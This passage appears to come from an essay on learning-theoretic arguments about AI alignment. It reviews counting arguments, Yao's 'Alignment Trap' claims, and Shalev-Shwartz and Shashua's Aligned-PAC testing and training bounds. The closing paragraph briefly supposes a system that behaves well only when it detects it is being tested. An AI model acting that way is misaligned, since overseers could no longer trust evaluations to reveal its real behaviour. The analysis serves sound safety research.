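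Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible acts and a network has seen correct labels for a billion of them. For any act it hasn't seen, exactly half of the rules that fit these labels permit the act. If training picked one of the fitting rules at random, the network would do no better on new acts than a coin toss. Real networks often do much better, so training must favour some rules over others.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that we should count programs instead of rules. Simple rules then get more weight, so the count no longer implies that networks can't generalise. This is a fair defence of counting, but it makes the argument depend on how simple each goal is for a network to represent and whether behaviour in training rules that goal out. We can't learn either from the number of possible goals.

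### Claims from 2025 and 2026

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims to prove that safe policies have "measure zero", meaning they take up no volume in the space of possible policies. Even if this is true, a learner could still hit a target that small. The straight line through two points takes up no area on a sheet of paper, yet anyone with a ruler can draw it. Yao's proof also assumes at least one safety rule that depends on facts missing from the training data, so it takes the problem of missing information for granted.

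Yao also argues that machine learning can't be made safe because nobody could write a comprehensive set of examples without already knowing the whole rule. The PAC bound is a counterexample if a nearly correct rule is good enough, since a teacher only has to label random acts as they come up. Yao further claims that safety rules contain more incompressible information than any feasible network can store, but elsewhere in the preprint he calls safety "a highly compressible concept", which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

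Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, take a more constructive approach, which they call *Aligned-PAC learning*. They replace the single specification with a collection of requirements. Each requirement has a loss function ℓ that scores a system's behaviour, a distribution D of situations to test it in, and a threshold τ for the acceptable average loss. The aim is to find a system h that minimises

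P(average of ℓ(h, x) over situations x from D > τ),

where the probability is over requirements drawn at random from a larger population.

A self-driving car might have to meet one requirement for how closely it imitates people on ordinary roads and another for how often it crashes in hazardous situations. If the designers averaged its performance over ordinary driving, slightly better steering on wide roads could outweigh much worse reactions to rare hazards. With separate thresholds, the car gets no credit for improving on a requirement it already meets. The designers can also give hazards a lot of weight, even if they rarely occur on the road.

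Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that checking a finished system can take fairly little testing. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and the designers want to detect any system whose loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 1 per cent of requirements. They can draw 922 new requirements at random, test the system in 35 situations for each, and accept it only if it meets every threshold in these tests. A system that bad would have at most a 1 per cent chance of passing. The number of tests, 32,270, doesn't depend on how complicated the system is or how long a full specification of human values would be.

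Training a system to meet the requirements is harder. Their method trains a series of models, giving more weight each time to requirements that the earlier models met poorly, and picks one of the models at random for each use. It assumes that every round produces a model that beats the weighted average of the thresholds by some fixed amount. If this amount is 0.1 and there are 1,000 requirements, the theorem needs about 37,000 rounds for 99 per cent confidence. Even then, the theorem covers only the requirements used in training. Their analysis leaves open how many requirements a system has to train on before it also meets new ones.

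All these guarantees depend on how well the population of requirements represents what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI could help write the requirements, but warn that it might share the trained system's blind spots. If both the AI and the designers leave out the requirement that happy figures be conscious, a system could pass every test and still make mechanical dolls. The tests would also miss a system that behaved well only when it detected that it was being tested.
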